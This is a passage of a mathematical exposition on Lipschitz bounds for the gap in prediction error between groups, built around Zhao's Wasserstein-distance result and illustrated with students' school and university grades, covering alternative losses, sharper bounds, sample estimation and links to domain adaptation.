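| | Sloped predictor (ρ = 0.5) | Flat predictor (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the losses | 0 | 0.8 |
| After the reverse triangle inequality | 0.2 | 0.8 |
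| After the triangle inequality | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| After the Lipschitz condition | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| After Cauchy–Schwarz | 1.61 | 1.44 |

For the sloped predictor, most of the slack comes from bounding the differences in predictions and targets separately. Clara's prediction is 0.6 higher than David's and her target is 0.8 higher, so the two differences nearly cancel, but the triangle inequality adds them. This happens with any reasonably accurate predictor, because its predictions rise and fall with the targets. The bound would be the same for a predictor with the same ρ whose predictions fell as the targets rose.

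### Why the constant cannot be lower

Each of the four lines can be loose, but all four can also hold with equality at once. Let h(x) = ρx with a single feature, and compare the points (0, 0) and (ρ, −1). At the first point the prediction and the target are both 0, so the loss is 0. At the second point the prediction is ρ² and the target is −1, so the loss is ρ² + 1. The distance between the points is √(ρ² + 1), so the difference in losses divided by the distance is √(ρ² + 1).

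The same thing can happen with ordinary grades. Suppose one student has grades of 3.0 at school and 3.0 at university, and another has 3.2 and 2.6. The sloped predictor returns 3.0 and 3.1, so the losses are 0 and 0.5. The students are √(0.04 + 0.16) ≈ 0.447 apart, and 0.5 / 0.447 ≈ 1.118, which is √1.25. The second student did better at school but worse at university, which is necessary for equality in the triangle inequality.

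Such a pair exists for any predictor with ρ > 0. Both people are on the predictor's steepest stretch, and the first has a target equal to her prediction. The second person's target differs from the first's by Δx / ρ, in the opposite direction to the change in prediction. So √(ρ² + 1) is the exact Lipschitz constant of the loss whenever every combination of features and target is possible. In a real population many combinations never occur, and a smaller constant may be enough. For the six students in the table, the sloped predictor's loss is always 0.1, so a constant of zero is enough.

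For linear predictors, the constant appeared before Zhao's paper. Chen and Paschalidis (2017), in *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization*, wanted to find patients who had received an abnormally high dose of radiation in CT scans. They needed a regression that a few corrupted records would not distort, so they minimised the worst average loss over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of their data. For h(x) = β · x and the absolute loss, they found that the loss grows at a rate of at most √(‖β‖² + 1) under straight-line distance. This is the same as Zhao's constant, because ‖β‖ is the Lipschitz constant of a linear predictor.

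*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) shows that if features and targets can take any value, the largest increase in average absolute loss over distributions within distance r of the data is exactly r · √(‖β‖² + 1). So no smaller constant works for averages either, at least when nothing else is known about how the distribution might change.

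### The target as an input

Two people with the same features can have different losses, as Anna and Emil do, so the loss cannot satisfy a Lipschitz condition in the features alone. We could leave out the target only if the features determined it. If y equalled f(x) for everybody, where f has Lipschitz constant σ, then Δy would be at most σ · Δx, and the loss would have a Lipschitz constant of at most ρ + σ in the features. School grades do not determine university grades, however, and other features would rarely determine the target either.

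This also explains why the constant does not fall below 1. A flat predictor always returns the same number c, so its loss |c − y| depends only on the target y. Plotted against y, the loss is a V with slopes of −1 and 1. Making a predictor less sensitive to features does not change these slopes.

Lowering ρ therefore helps less as ρ gets smaller. Going from ρ = 10 to ρ = 5 nearly halves the constant, from 10.05 to 5.10. Going from 1 to 0.5 lowers it by 21%, and from 0.5 to 0.25 by only 8%. A university that already uses a predictor with ρ = 0.5 could lower its constant by only another 11%, even if it gave everybody the same prediction.

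### How to combine the two distances

The square root in √(ρ² + 1) comes from the Euclidean distance between points in the joint space, not from the predictor. Up to ρ · Δx + Δy, the proof makes no use of this distance, and any distance for the features will do. Other ways of combining Δx and Δy give other constants. If we simply add them, then

ρ · Δx + Δy ≤ max(ρ, 1) · (Δx + Δy),

and the constant is the larger of ρ and 1. If we take the larger of Δx and Δy as the joint distance, the constant is ρ + 1. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) treats the general case for linear predictors, with Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz to other ways of measuring length.

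A smaller constant is not necessarily better, because the distance between the groups also changes. For the six students, the actual error gap is 0.4 for the flat predictor and zero for the sloped one. Here are the corresponding limits on the gap.

| Joint distance | Lipschitz constant of the loss | W1 between the groups | Limit for the flat predictor | Limit for the sloped predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
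| √(Δx² + Δy²) | √(ρ² + 1) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Δx + Δy | larger of ρ and 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Larger of Δx and Δy | ρ + 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| ρ · Δx + Δy | 1 | 0.40 (flat), 0.60 (sloped) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The last row omits Cauchy–Schwarz and uses the weighted sum itself as the distance. Its limit is never higher than the others, because each of them comes from replacing this sum with something at least as large. For the flat predictor, it equals the actual gap. The third row matches it here only because Δx and Δy are both 0.4 for every pair in the best coupling. But the weighted sum contains ρ, so we have to recompute the distance between the groups for each new ρ, whereas we can compute Zhao's Euclidean distance once and use it for all predictors.

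The Euclidean version also depends on units. If we weight differences in targets by λ, the joint distance becomes √(Δx² + λ² · Δy²). Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the vectors (ρ, 1/λ) and (Δx, λ · Δy) gives a constant of √(ρ² + 1/λ²). Chen and Paschalidis recommend such weights when the coordinates differ substantially in scale, and their general formula reduces to this one.

A change of units has the same effect as a weight. Suppose the university converts its own grades to a hundred-point scale but keeps school grades on the four-point scale, so that every prediction and target becomes 25 times as large. The sloped predictor's ρ rises from 0.5 to 12.5, and the constant rises to √(12.5² + 1) ≈ 12.54. The groups are now √(0.4² + 10²) ≈ 10.01 apart, so the limit on the error gap is about 125 points. That is 5.0 on the four-point scale, up from 0.63 before the conversion. Since no error on that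 scale can exceed 4, the bound is now useless, even though only the units have changed.

This does not happen with the weighted sum, because the product ρ · Δx is always in the units of the predictions and can be added to Δy on any scale. In the example, the sum is 12.5 × 0.4 + 10 = 15 points, which is 0.6 on the four-point scale, as before. Anyone who prefers the Euclidean distance should at least choose the units so that neither term dominates.

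As λ grows, the constant approaches ρ, but the distance between the groups grows without limit unless their target distributions are identical. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that many standard regression methods correspond to an infinite weight on the target. They call the underlying model counterintuitive because it assumes that every future target already appears in the data. An infinite weight is useless for most comparisons between groups. In the example, women and men have different distributions of university grades, so the distance between them would be infinite.

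### Other losses that depend only on the error

Let the signed error be z = h(x) − y. If a loss is a function L(z) whose slope is never steeper than K, the difference between two people's losses is at most K times the difference between their signed errors. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the constant is K · √(ρ² + 1).

One such loss is the *quantile loss*, also called pinball loss, which is used for predictors meant to overestimate or underestimate. The loss is τ for each unit by which a prediction is too low and 1 − τ for each unit by which it is too high. With τ = 0.9, predicting 3.0 for a student who earns 3.5 gives a loss of 0.45, while predicting 3.5 for one who earns 3.0 gives a loss of 0.05. The steepest slope is max(τ, 1 − τ), here 0.9, so the Lipschitz constant is 0.9 · √(ρ² + 1). With τ = 0.5, the quantile loss is half the absolute loss and has half the constant.

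The squared loss z² has no steepest slope. If the error grows from 0.1 to 0.2, the squared loss rises by 0.03. If it grows from 10 to 10.1, the loss rises by 2.01, although the change in the error is the same. We get a finite constant only by limiting the size of the errors. Suppose all predictions and targets lie between −M and M, an assumption that Chi and colleagues also make for their own analysis of squared errors. No error can then exceed 2M in size, and for two errors z and z′

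|z² − z′²| = |z + z′| · |z − z′| ≤ 4M · |z − z′|.

The constant is therefore 4M · √(ρ² + 1). A predictor's loss can change at a rate arbitrarily close to this constant, but only near the worst possible error, where the prediction is M and the target is −M, or the reverse.

Only the width of the range matters, so for grades from 0 to 4 we can take M = 2. The flat predictor's constant is then 8, and the limit on its squared error gap is 8 × 0.57 ≈ 4.5, while the actual gap is 0.32. If the university knew that its grades and predictions always lay between 2.7 and 3.5, as they do for the six students under this predictor, M would be 0.4 and the limit about 0.9. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, also use first-year college grades as an example. They scale the grades to lie between 0 and 1 and take half the squared error, which makes the factor in front of √(ρ² + 1) equal to 1.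 They also restrict predictions and targets to a bounded range for their other losses, but quantile loss would be Lipschitz without this restriction.

No multiple of W1 can limit the change in average squared loss on an unbounded range. Suppose 1,000 people all have correct predictions, and the target of one of them rises by 1,000 while the predictor stays the same. People have then moved by an average distance of 1, and the average absolute loss has risen by 1, but the average squared loss has risen by 1,000² / 1,000 = 1,000. With a million people and a change of a million, the average distance would still be 1, but the average squared loss would rise by a million. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) excludes W1 from its study of squared loss for this reason. The loss grows faster than the distance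 people are moved, so the worst case is infinite.

The Wasserstein distance of order 2, W2, averages the squared distances within pairs and then takes the square root, so a few large moves count for more than they do in W1. In the example with 1,000 people, W2 is √1,000 ≈ 32, and the root mean squared error also rises by about 32. Two groups' root mean squared errors can differ by at most √(ρ² + 1) · W2(μ0, μ1), with no restriction on the range. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) similarly combines a Lipschitz loss raised to the power p with the Wasserstein distance of order p. W2 is never smaller than W1, and it is much larger if a few people are far from everybody else.

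The *Huber loss* is another option. It equals z²/2 for errors up to a threshold δ and continues as a straight line with slope δ beyond it. Its Lipschitz constant is δ · √(ρ² + 1) on any range, so a university can penalise larger errors disproportionately up to the threshold and still use W1.

### Logistic loss and the general condition

For yes-or-no targets, the loss often depends on more than the difference between prediction and target. The *logistic loss* is log(1 + e^(−y · h(x))), where y is 1 or −1 and h(x) is a score that can be any number. A large positive score is a confident prediction of 1. With the target fixed, the loss changes by less than the score does, so quite different scores can have similar losses. But if the target changes and the score stays the same, the loss changes by exactly |h(x)|. For a score of 4, the loss is 0.02 if the target is 1 and 4.02 if the target is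 −1.

As with squared loss, the range of scores has to be limited. If all scores lie between −B and B, changing the target changes the loss by at most B. The two targets are 2 apart, so the slope in the target is at most B/2. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to (ρ, B/2) instead of (ρ, 1) gives a constant of √(ρ² + B²/4). With ρ = 0.5 and B = 4 this is about 2.06, almost all of it due to the slope in the target. Agarwal and colleagues limit the scores and then divide the loss by a number large enough to make its slope at most 1 in both prediction and target, which only changes the unit of the loss. For scores between −4 and 4 they would divide by about 8, so a gap of 0.1 in their loss is a gap of about 0.8 in the ordinary one.

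Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, start from a general assumption of this kind. In their setting, a data manager alters a dataset before distributing it, so that the models other people train on it will be fairer. They assume that the predictor is Lipschitz and that the loss is Lipschitz in each of its arguments separately. This means that if either the prediction or the target stays fixed, changing the other changes the loss by at most K times as much. If we change first the prediction and then the target, the two changes add up to at most

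K · (ρ · Δx + Δy).

For K = 1, this is the line in Zhao's proof just before the Cauchy–Schwarz step. Zhao derives it for the absolute loss, while Sohn and colleagues make the assumptions needed to obtain it for many losses at once.

They also use it to bound how much worse a user's model might perform on the altered data than the manager's own model. One term is the change in the features multiplied by the sum of two predictors' Lipschitz constants, and another accounts for the change in the targets. With K = 1, Lipschitz constants of 0.5 and changes of at most 0.1 in both features and targets, the feature term is 0.1 and the target term is 0.2, for a total of 0.3. A third term covers any difference in performance between the two models on the original data. Keeping features and targets separate makes sense here because the manager sets a limit for each and may not be allowed to alter the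 targets at all.

Sohn and colleagues say that absolute, hinge and logistic loss satisfy their assumption, and they handle squared loss separately. Cross-entropy, which is the logistic loss written in terms of probabilities, needs a correction because it becomes infinite when a model gives the true outcome a probability of zero. Sohn and colleagues suggest keeping the probabilities away from 0 and 1. This bounds the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, but the bound can be large. If probabilities must stay between 0.01 and 0.99, the slope can still reach 100. A loss that only counts wrong yes-or-no decisions jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and this kind of correction can't make its slope finite there.

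The predictor may also fail to be Lipschitz. Models built from decision trees divide people into boxes and make one prediction for each box, so their predictions jump at the edges. Sohn and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the same altered data and found that, in some settings, fairness varied much more across the models when a boosted-tree model was included. They suggest that its jumps may be responsible. But they also tested random forests and nearest-neighbour models, whose predictions jump too, so the comparison does not show that violating the Lipschitz condition caused the extra variation.

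## From individual losses to the error gap between groups

If each member of one group is paired with a member of the other, a limit on how much two people's losses can differ also limits the difference between the groups' average losses. Dwork and colleagues used this idea in 2011 to limit how differently a Lipschitz rule can treat two groups, and Zhao later applied it to errors.

### How differently a Lipschitz rule can treat two groups

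Suppose a university admits students by a lottery that satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues define the *bias* between two groups as the largest difference in their average chances of admission that any such lottery allows. This definition needs only two outcomes. If a lottery has more, one can merge all outcomes that are more common in the first group into one and the rest into another. The merged lottery still satisfies the condition, and the total variation distance between the groups stays the same.

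They prove that, when total variation is the distance between lotteries, the bias is at most the earthmover distance between the groups. The proof requires the similarity measure d to be a metric, so the direct distance between two people is never greater than the distance through a third person. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the bias equals the earthmover distance.

The upper limit follows from any coupling of the two groups. A coupling pairs all of one group with all of the other, so the difference between the groups' average chances is the average difference within pairs. The difference within a pair is at most the distance between its two members, so the difference between the averages is at most the average distance within pairs. This holds for every coupling, including the one with the smallest average distance.

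Dwork and colleagues prove the equality using linear programming. The unknowns in the program for the bias are people's chances of admission, and its dual is the program for the earthmover distance. A linear program and its dual have the same optimal value. The limit of 1 on distances matters because chances lie between 0 and 1. For example, two people who are 3 apart have an earthmover distance of 3, but their chances cannot differ by more than 1.

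If we again set the distance between two applicants at half their difference in school grade, the earthmover distance between the three women and the three men is 0.2. A lottery that gives an applicant with grade x a chance of 0.5 · (x − 2.6) reaches this limit. The women's chances are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the men's are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so the averages are 0.4 and 0.2. The upper limit also holds for the stricter relative measure of distance between lotteries, but Dwork and colleagues left open how large the bias can be under that measure.

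The theorem gives little protection to groups that are far apart. In one example from the paper, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and the similarity measure divides everyone into two distant clusters that correspond roughly to low and high credit scores. The lower cluster contains 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority. If the clusters are 1 apart, the earthmover distance between the two groups is about 0.8. A lender can then show the better loan offer only to the upper cluster, which contains 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority, without violating the Lipschitz condition.

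### Zhao's bound and two ways to prove it

Let e0 and e1 be the average losses of the two groups. Zhao's proposition is that if h has Lipschitz constant ρ, then

|e0 − e1| ≤ √(ρ² + 1) · W1(μ0, μ1).

The proof by couplings follows the same steps as for admission chances. Take any coupling, and let (X, Y) and (X′, Y′) be the features and targets of two partners. Then

|e0 − e1|

= |average of ℓ(X, Y) − ℓ(X′, Y′)| (the coupling uses up both groups)

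≤ average of |ℓ(X, Y) − ℓ(X′, Y′)| (differences in opposite directions no longer cancel)

≤ √(ρ² + 1) · average distance between (X, Y) and (X′, Y′) (Lipschitz constant of the loss).

For the best coupling, the last average equals W1(μ0, μ1). Any other coupling also gives a valid limit, so a university that cannot find the best one can use a rough pairing and accept a higher limit. If it pairs the six students in reverse order of school grade, the average distance is 0.80 instead of 0.57. The proof uses the Lipschitz condition only for paired people, so the coupling's limit holds even if the predictor violates the condition for other pairs.

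Zhao's own proof uses *Kantorovich duality*, a theorem that describes W1 without any pairing:

W1(μ0, μ1) = the largest value of |average of f in group 0 − average of f in group 1|,

over all functions f with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The loss divided by √(ρ² + 1) is such a function, so its two averages differ by at most W1(μ0, μ1). Multiplying by √(ρ² + 1) gives the bound.

In this version, W1 is the difference for the worst possible function. The loss is just one function, so the bound is often loose. For the six students, a worst function is (x + y)/√2, which is high for those with good grades at both school and university. To reach the bound, a loss would have to rise in the same direction. The loss of the predictor h(x) = 5 − x does this. The predictor gives lower university grades to students with better school grades, and all its predictions are too low, so its loss is x +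 y − 5. The average loss is 1.7 for the women and 0.9 for the men. The gap of 0.8 equals √2 · 0.57, the limit for ρ = 1. So no smaller limit holds for all predictors with ρ = 1, but it takes an absurd predictor to reach this one. Zhao writes that the gap is "exactly given by" the Wasserstein distance, which is too strong, because the bound is only an upper limit.

### Why the distance has to include the targets

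Zhao occasionally uses μ0 and μ1 for the features alone, so it is easy to misread W1(μ0, μ1) as the distance between the groups' school records instead of between the joint distributions. The proposition would be false under that reading.

Adding a separate comparison of the targets would not help. Suppose two women have school and university grades of (3.0, 3.0) and (3.4, 3.4), and two men have (3.0, 3.4) and (3.4, 3.0). The groups have the same school grades and the same university grades, so both separate distances are zero. Yet the predictor h(x) = x is right for both women and wrong by 0.4 for both men. The groups differ only in how school and university grades are paired, and only the joint distance captures this. That distance is 0.4, so for ρ = 1 the bound is √2 · 0.4 ≈ 0.57.

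### A sharper form of the bound

Without the Cauchy–Schwarz step, the limit on the difference between two people's losses is ρ · Δx + Δy. If we average this sum over a coupling, we get

|e0 − e1| ≤ the minimum, over all couplings, of the average of ρ · ‖X − X′‖ + |Y − Y′|.

To see how much this form can improve on Zhao's, suppose group 1 is a copy of group 0 with everybody's x raised by 0.3 and y by 0.4. If we pair each person with her copy, every distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The groups' average points are also 0.5 apart, so no coupling has a smaller average distance, and W1(μ0, μ1) = 0.5. The same pairing is best for the sharper form, because in any coupling the average difference is at least 0.3 in x and at least 0.4 in y.

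| ρ | Zhao's form: √(ρ² + 1) · 0.5 | Sharper form: 0.3ρ + 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1.118 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.025 | 3.4 |

The two forms agree only at ρ = 0.75, where Δx = ρ · Δy. For large ρ, Zhao's form is up to two thirds higher because it multiplies the whole distance, including the part from the targets, by roughly ρ.

In this example, the sharper form is the lowest possible limit that depends only on ρ. For ρ = 2, suppose h(x) = c − 2x, with c so low that every prediction is too low. The loss is then y + 2x − c, which is higher by 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 for every copy, so the gap is exactly 1.0.

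The same kind of sum appears in *Joint Distribution Optimal Transportation for Domain Adaptation* (2017), which presents a method for transferring a predictor from one population to another. The method pairs people to minimise α times the distance between their features plus a loss between their targets. α is a setting that balances features against targets, but the corresponding weight in the bound on the error gap must be at least ρ.

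### Two sources of the gap

Groups can differ in their features and in how the features relate to the target. To separate these two differences, suppose the target is a function of the features, f0 in group 0 and f1 in group 1. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of f0, and let e* be the average loss group 1 would have if its members kept their features but got their targets from f0.

Going from e0 to e* changes only the features. The loss |h(x) − f0(x)| is a function of x alone, with a Lipschitz constant of at most ρ + K, so e0 and e* differ by at most ρ + K times the distance between the groups' feature distributions. Going from e* to e1 changes only the targets, and each person's loss changes by at most |f0(x) − f1(x)|. Together,

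|e0 − e1| ≤ (ρ + K) · W1(features) + average of |f0(x) − f1(x)| over group 1.

One can also swap the roles of the groups and use the lower limit. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) similarly bounds the error in a new population by the sum of the error in the old population, a distance between the feature distributions, and the average difference between the functions, taken over whichever population gives the smaller average.

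For the six students, the women's university grades are 1.6 + 0.5x and the men's are 1.4 + 0.5x, so a man's university grade is 0.2 lower than that of a woman with the same school grade. Here K = 0.5 and the school grades are 0.4 apart, so the limit for the flat predictor is 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4. Its average loss is 0.2 for the women and 0.6 for the men, so the actual gap equals the limit. If the men's university grades followed the women's formula, the men's average loss would be 0.4. Half of the gap therefore comes from the men's lower school grades and half from their lower university grades at a given school grade.

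The constant ρ appears only in the first term. A less sensitive predictor can lower that term, but never below K · W1(features), and it doesn't change the second term. The second term would remain even if both groups had identical school records.

In reality, students with the same record earn different grades. The argument still works if we replace f0(x) and f1(x) with the grade distributions of people with features x in each group. K then limits how quickly group 0's distribution changes with x, measured by W1. The last term becomes the average W1 distance between women's and men's grade distributions at the same x. Estimating it requires enough people from both groups with similar records.

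### Groups that nobody has named

The Lipschitz condition does not depend on how people are grouped, so one predictor with one value of ρ satisfies the bound for every pair of groups. The university can compare women with men, rural with urban applicants, or two groups defined years later. Each comparison requires only the distance between the two groups. For more than two groups, *Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness Guarantees in Equitable Deep Learning* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap as the largest difference in average loss between any two groups. This gap is at most √(ρ² + 1) times the largest distance between any two groups.

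Rules about particular groups do not extend in this way. Statistical parity between two groups, for example, guarantees nothing about their subgroups. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertiser who shows an ad to minority members who are likely to want the product and to majority members who are very unlikely to want it. Both groups see the ad equally often, which satisfies statistical parity, but most people who click on it will belong to the minority.

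The Lipschitz guarantee covers subgroups too, but it can be much weaker for them. The women and men in the example are 0.57 apart on average, but Clara and David are 1.44 apart. If we treat Clara and David as groups of one, the bound is the previous section's limit on the difference between two people's losses.

If group 0 makes up a share p of the population, its distance from the whole population is (1 − p) · W1(μ0, μ1), because only people outside the group contribute to that distance. If 80% of the students are women, the women's average loss can differ from the overall average by at most 0.2 times the limit on the error gap, and the men's by up to 0.8 times that limit. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to how well a predictor works for a small group. Zhao makes the same point about the cost of statistical parity.

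Taturyan and colleagues vary the share π of group 1 while keeping the distribution within each group fixed. For yes-or-no predictions, the overall rate of positive predictions is r0 + π · (r1 − r0), where r0 and r1 are the rates in the two groups. This rate changes linearly with π, and the slope is the gap between the groups. Average losses follow the same formula. If the share of men rises from 50% to 80%, the flat predictor's overall loss rises from 0.40 to 0.52, which is 0.3 times its error gap of 0.4. Zhao's bound limits the change to 0.3 · 0.57 = 0.17. So a university that knows ρ and the distance between its groups can also bound how much a change in its intake will affect the predictor's overall accuracy, as long as the distribution within each group stays the same.

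### Estimating the distance from samples

W1(μ0, μ1) is a distance between whole populations, but a university has only samples, so it usually estimates W1 by the distance between the two samples. By the triangle inequality, the error of this estimate is at most the sum of each sample's distance from its own population. If one group is much smaller, its sample usually contributes most of the error.

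*On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) bounds how quickly a sample of N people approaches its population on average. Up to a constant factor, the bounds for W1 are as follows.

| Dimensions | Expected distance from sample to population | Sample size needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(−1/2) | 4 times as large |
| 2 | N^(−1/2) · log(1 + N) | somewhat more than 4 times |
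| 3 | N^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 11 | N^(−1/11) | 2,048 times |

The target counts as a dimension, so the last row applies to a predictor with ten features. The limits assume that extreme values are rare enough. *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates them for W1 and requires that some power of the values higher than the square have a finite average. Grades on a bounded scale always meet this condition.

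Fournier and Guillin give examples to show that the rates cannot be much better in general. Suppose half of a population has one grade and half has another. In a random sample, the share with the first grade will typically be off by about N^(−1/2), and this much weight has to move from one grade to the other. For many dimensions, they spread a population evenly over a cube and divide the cube into about N small cubes with sides proportional to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. If N people are sampled at random, on average more than a third of the small cubes contain nobody from the sample. Most people in the population who belong in those cubes are then at a distance of order N^(−1/d) from everyone in the sample. With 11 dimensions and a sample of 1,823, the number of law students in Zhao's data, N^(−1/11) is still about 0.5.

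In *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures in Wasserstein distance*, Weed and Bach (2017) likewise find that the empirical measure of a d-dimensional distribution converges at a rate of exactly N^(−1/d). But a table with ten columns need not be ten-dimensional in this sense. Fournier and Guillin note that convergence can be much faster for irregular distributions, such as one concentrated on a few points. The estimate may therefore be better than the number of columns suggests if most features take only a few values.

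Random variation from one sample to the next is a smaller problem. Zhao uses a result of Weed and Bach that, for people who are never more than 1 apart, can be written as

probability that the distance from sample to population exceeds its expected value by t or more ≤ e^(−2Nt²).

The bound on this probability does not depend on the number of dimensions. With 1,000 people, the probability of exceeding the expected value by 0.05 is below 1%. High dimensions are difficult because the expected value itself is large.

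The distance between two samples is on average at least as large as the true distance between the groups. For example, if we split one population into two groups at random, the true distance is zero, but samples from the two groups will almost never coincide. The resulting limit on the error gap therefore tends to be too high, and with many features it may be far too high to be useful.

A university that already has a predictor and both groups' grades can estimate the error gap without W1, by subtracting one group's average loss from the other's. The error of this estimate shrinks like N^(−1/2) for any number of features. Estimating W1(μ0, μ1) requires the same grades and is much less precise, but the resulting bound applies to every predictor with a given ρ, including those not yet trained. The distance between the groups' features alone can be estimated before any grades exist, but bounding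 the error gap then requires an assumption about how features relate to grades.

### A bound based on total variation

Chi and colleagues looked for the sources of the error gap without using a Lipschitz condition. Their theorem states that, for squared loss with all predictions and targets between −M and M, the error gap is at most

8M² · TV(targets) + 3M · average difference between the groups' mean predictions at the same target.

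TV is the total variation distance, and we take the average over the targets of whichever group gives the lower value. We now make the comparisons in the reverse of the order above, first comparing how often each university grade occurs among women and men, and then how the predictor treats women and men who earned the same grade.

Their proof expands the squared error into h² − 2yh + y². The average of y² differs between the groups by at most 2M² · TV(targets). The remaining part, h² − 2yh, is at most 3M² in absolute value. To bound its gap between the groups, they first replace one group's targets with the other's, which adds at most 6M² · TV(targets). They then replace the predictions at each target, which is supposed to add at most the term with 3M.

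This last step is wrong, and the theorem is false as stated. Suppose every student earns 3.0, and the predictor returns 3.0 for all women, but 2.0 for half of the men and 4.0 for the other half. Measuring grades from 3.0 gives M = 1. The targets have the same distribution in both groups, and the mean prediction is 3.0 in both, so the theorem limits the error gap to zero. But the average squared error is 0 for the women and 1 for the men. The proof assumes that the averages of h² can differ by at most M times the difference between the averages of h. This fails in the example because the men's values of h, −1 and +1, average to 0 like the women's, but their squares average to 1.

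We can repair the theorem by comparing the whole distributions of predictions instead of their means. Squared errors lie between 0 and 4M², so exchanging the targets changes the average by at most 4M² · TV(targets). At a fixed target, the squared error changes at most 4M times as fast as the prediction. The error gap is therefore at most

4M² · TV(targets) + 4M · average W1 distance between the groups' predictions at the same target.

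The predictor may still have jumps. The first term is also half as large as in the original theorem, where it could exceed the largest possible gap, 4M², when the total variation was above one half.

The flat predictor gives everybody 3.5, so the second term is zero. One third of the women and one third of the men earned 3.1, and the other grades do not overlap, so TV(targets) = 2/3. The actual gap in squared error is 0.32.

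| Known range of grades and predictions | M | Total variation limit (repaired) | Lipschitz limit, 4M · W1(μ0, μ1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 2 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| 2.7 to 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.91 |

The total variation limit grows with M² and the Lipschitz limit only with M, so the better choice here depends on how narrow the range is. Total variation also ignores how far apart two grades are. If every man's university grade rose by 0.01, no man and woman would share a grade, and the total variation distance would jump from 2/3 to 1, even though the W1 distance between the groups' grades would fall from 0.40 to 0.39. With finely measured targets, the first term is therefore reliable only after grouping similar values or smoothing the distributions. The second term has a related problem because it compares women and men with the same grade, and there may be hardly any.

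Luo and colleagues split the gap in a similar way for yes-or-no targets, using how common positive cases are in each group and the losses among people with the same target. In their experiments with eye scans, chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of faces, differences between groups' feature distributions were associated with differences in performance, especially between racial groups. This association agrees with the bounds but does not test them closely, since groups whose features differ may also differ in other ways, such as how reliably doctors labelled their images.

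Total variation is a Wasserstein distance, as *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) explains. If any two different people are at distance 1, then W1 is the smallest possible share of people paired with someone not identical to them, which is the total variation distance. With this distance between people, any loss between 0 and B has a Lipschitz constant of at most B, however sharply it changes between similar people. Räz used the same distance to show that the Lipschitz condition can be empty. A bound based on total variation needs no Lipschitz predictor because it treats all differences between people as equally large.

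### The same argument in domain adaptation

*Domain adaptation* means using data from one population to make predictions for another, as when a hospital adopts a model that another hospital trained on its own patients. If the two populations are the two groups, the difference between their average losses is the error gap. But researchers in this field usually have no targets for the new population, so they cannot compute a joint distance and have to work with the features alone.

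Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, compare two predictors h and h′ that both have Lipschitz constant K. Their disagreement |h(x) − h′(x)| then has a constant of at most 2K. By Kantorovich duality, the average disagreement in one population differs from that in the other by at most 2K · W1(features). To get from disagreements to errors, we choose an h′ that is accurate in both populations and add its average losses, e0(h′) and e1(h′):

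|e0(h) − e1(h)| ≤ 2K · W1(features) + e0(h′) + e1(h′).

If the two predictors have different constants, the sum of those constants replaces 2K. For the flat predictor, with the sloped one as h′, the limit is (0 + 0.5) · 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, which again equals the actual gap. Unlike the separation into f0 and f1, this version does not require the features to determine the target. But without targets from the new population, nobody can check that h′ is accurate there.

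*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) had already used the Wasserstein distance to relate the errors in two populations for the smooth predictors that kernel methods produce. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), researchers proposed using this distance for domain adaptation in 2014, and the later bounds were meant to justify such algorithms. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) gave a bound for Lipschitz predictors that includes the distance between the two samples of features and a term for random variation.

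The step from a Lipschitz function to a difference between averages was well known when Zhao wrote in 2021. Zhao added the target to the distance, which removes the need for a second predictor h′, and interpreted ρ as a measure of individual fairness. The paper describes its result as the first connection between individual fairness, accuracy parity and the Wasserstein distance. That seems fair, although the interpretation is more novel than the mathematics.

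The two fields also use the bound for different purposes. Domain adaptation aims for a low error in the new population, so a small distance between populations is useful only if the predictor is accurate in the old one. Accuracy parity requires only equal errors, so a predictor that is equally bad for both groups satisfies it.

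## Yes-or-no decisions and error rates

The bound on the error gap limits how much average loss can differ between groups. But a university that predicts an applicant's chance of graduating usually has to admit or reject her, and she cares whether that decision is right. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023) note in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* that a model whose losses are fair does not necessarily make fair decisions.

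Suppose the target is 1 for applicants who would graduate and 0 for the others, and the predictor is h(x) = x, where x is a score between 0 and 1. Everybody in group 0 has a score of 0.49, everybody in group 1 has 0.51, and all of them would graduate. The average losses are 0.51 and 0.49, so the error gap is 0.02. If the university admits everyone with a prediction of at least 0.5, it wrongly rejects all of group 0 and correctly admits all of group 1, so the error rates are 100% and 0%.

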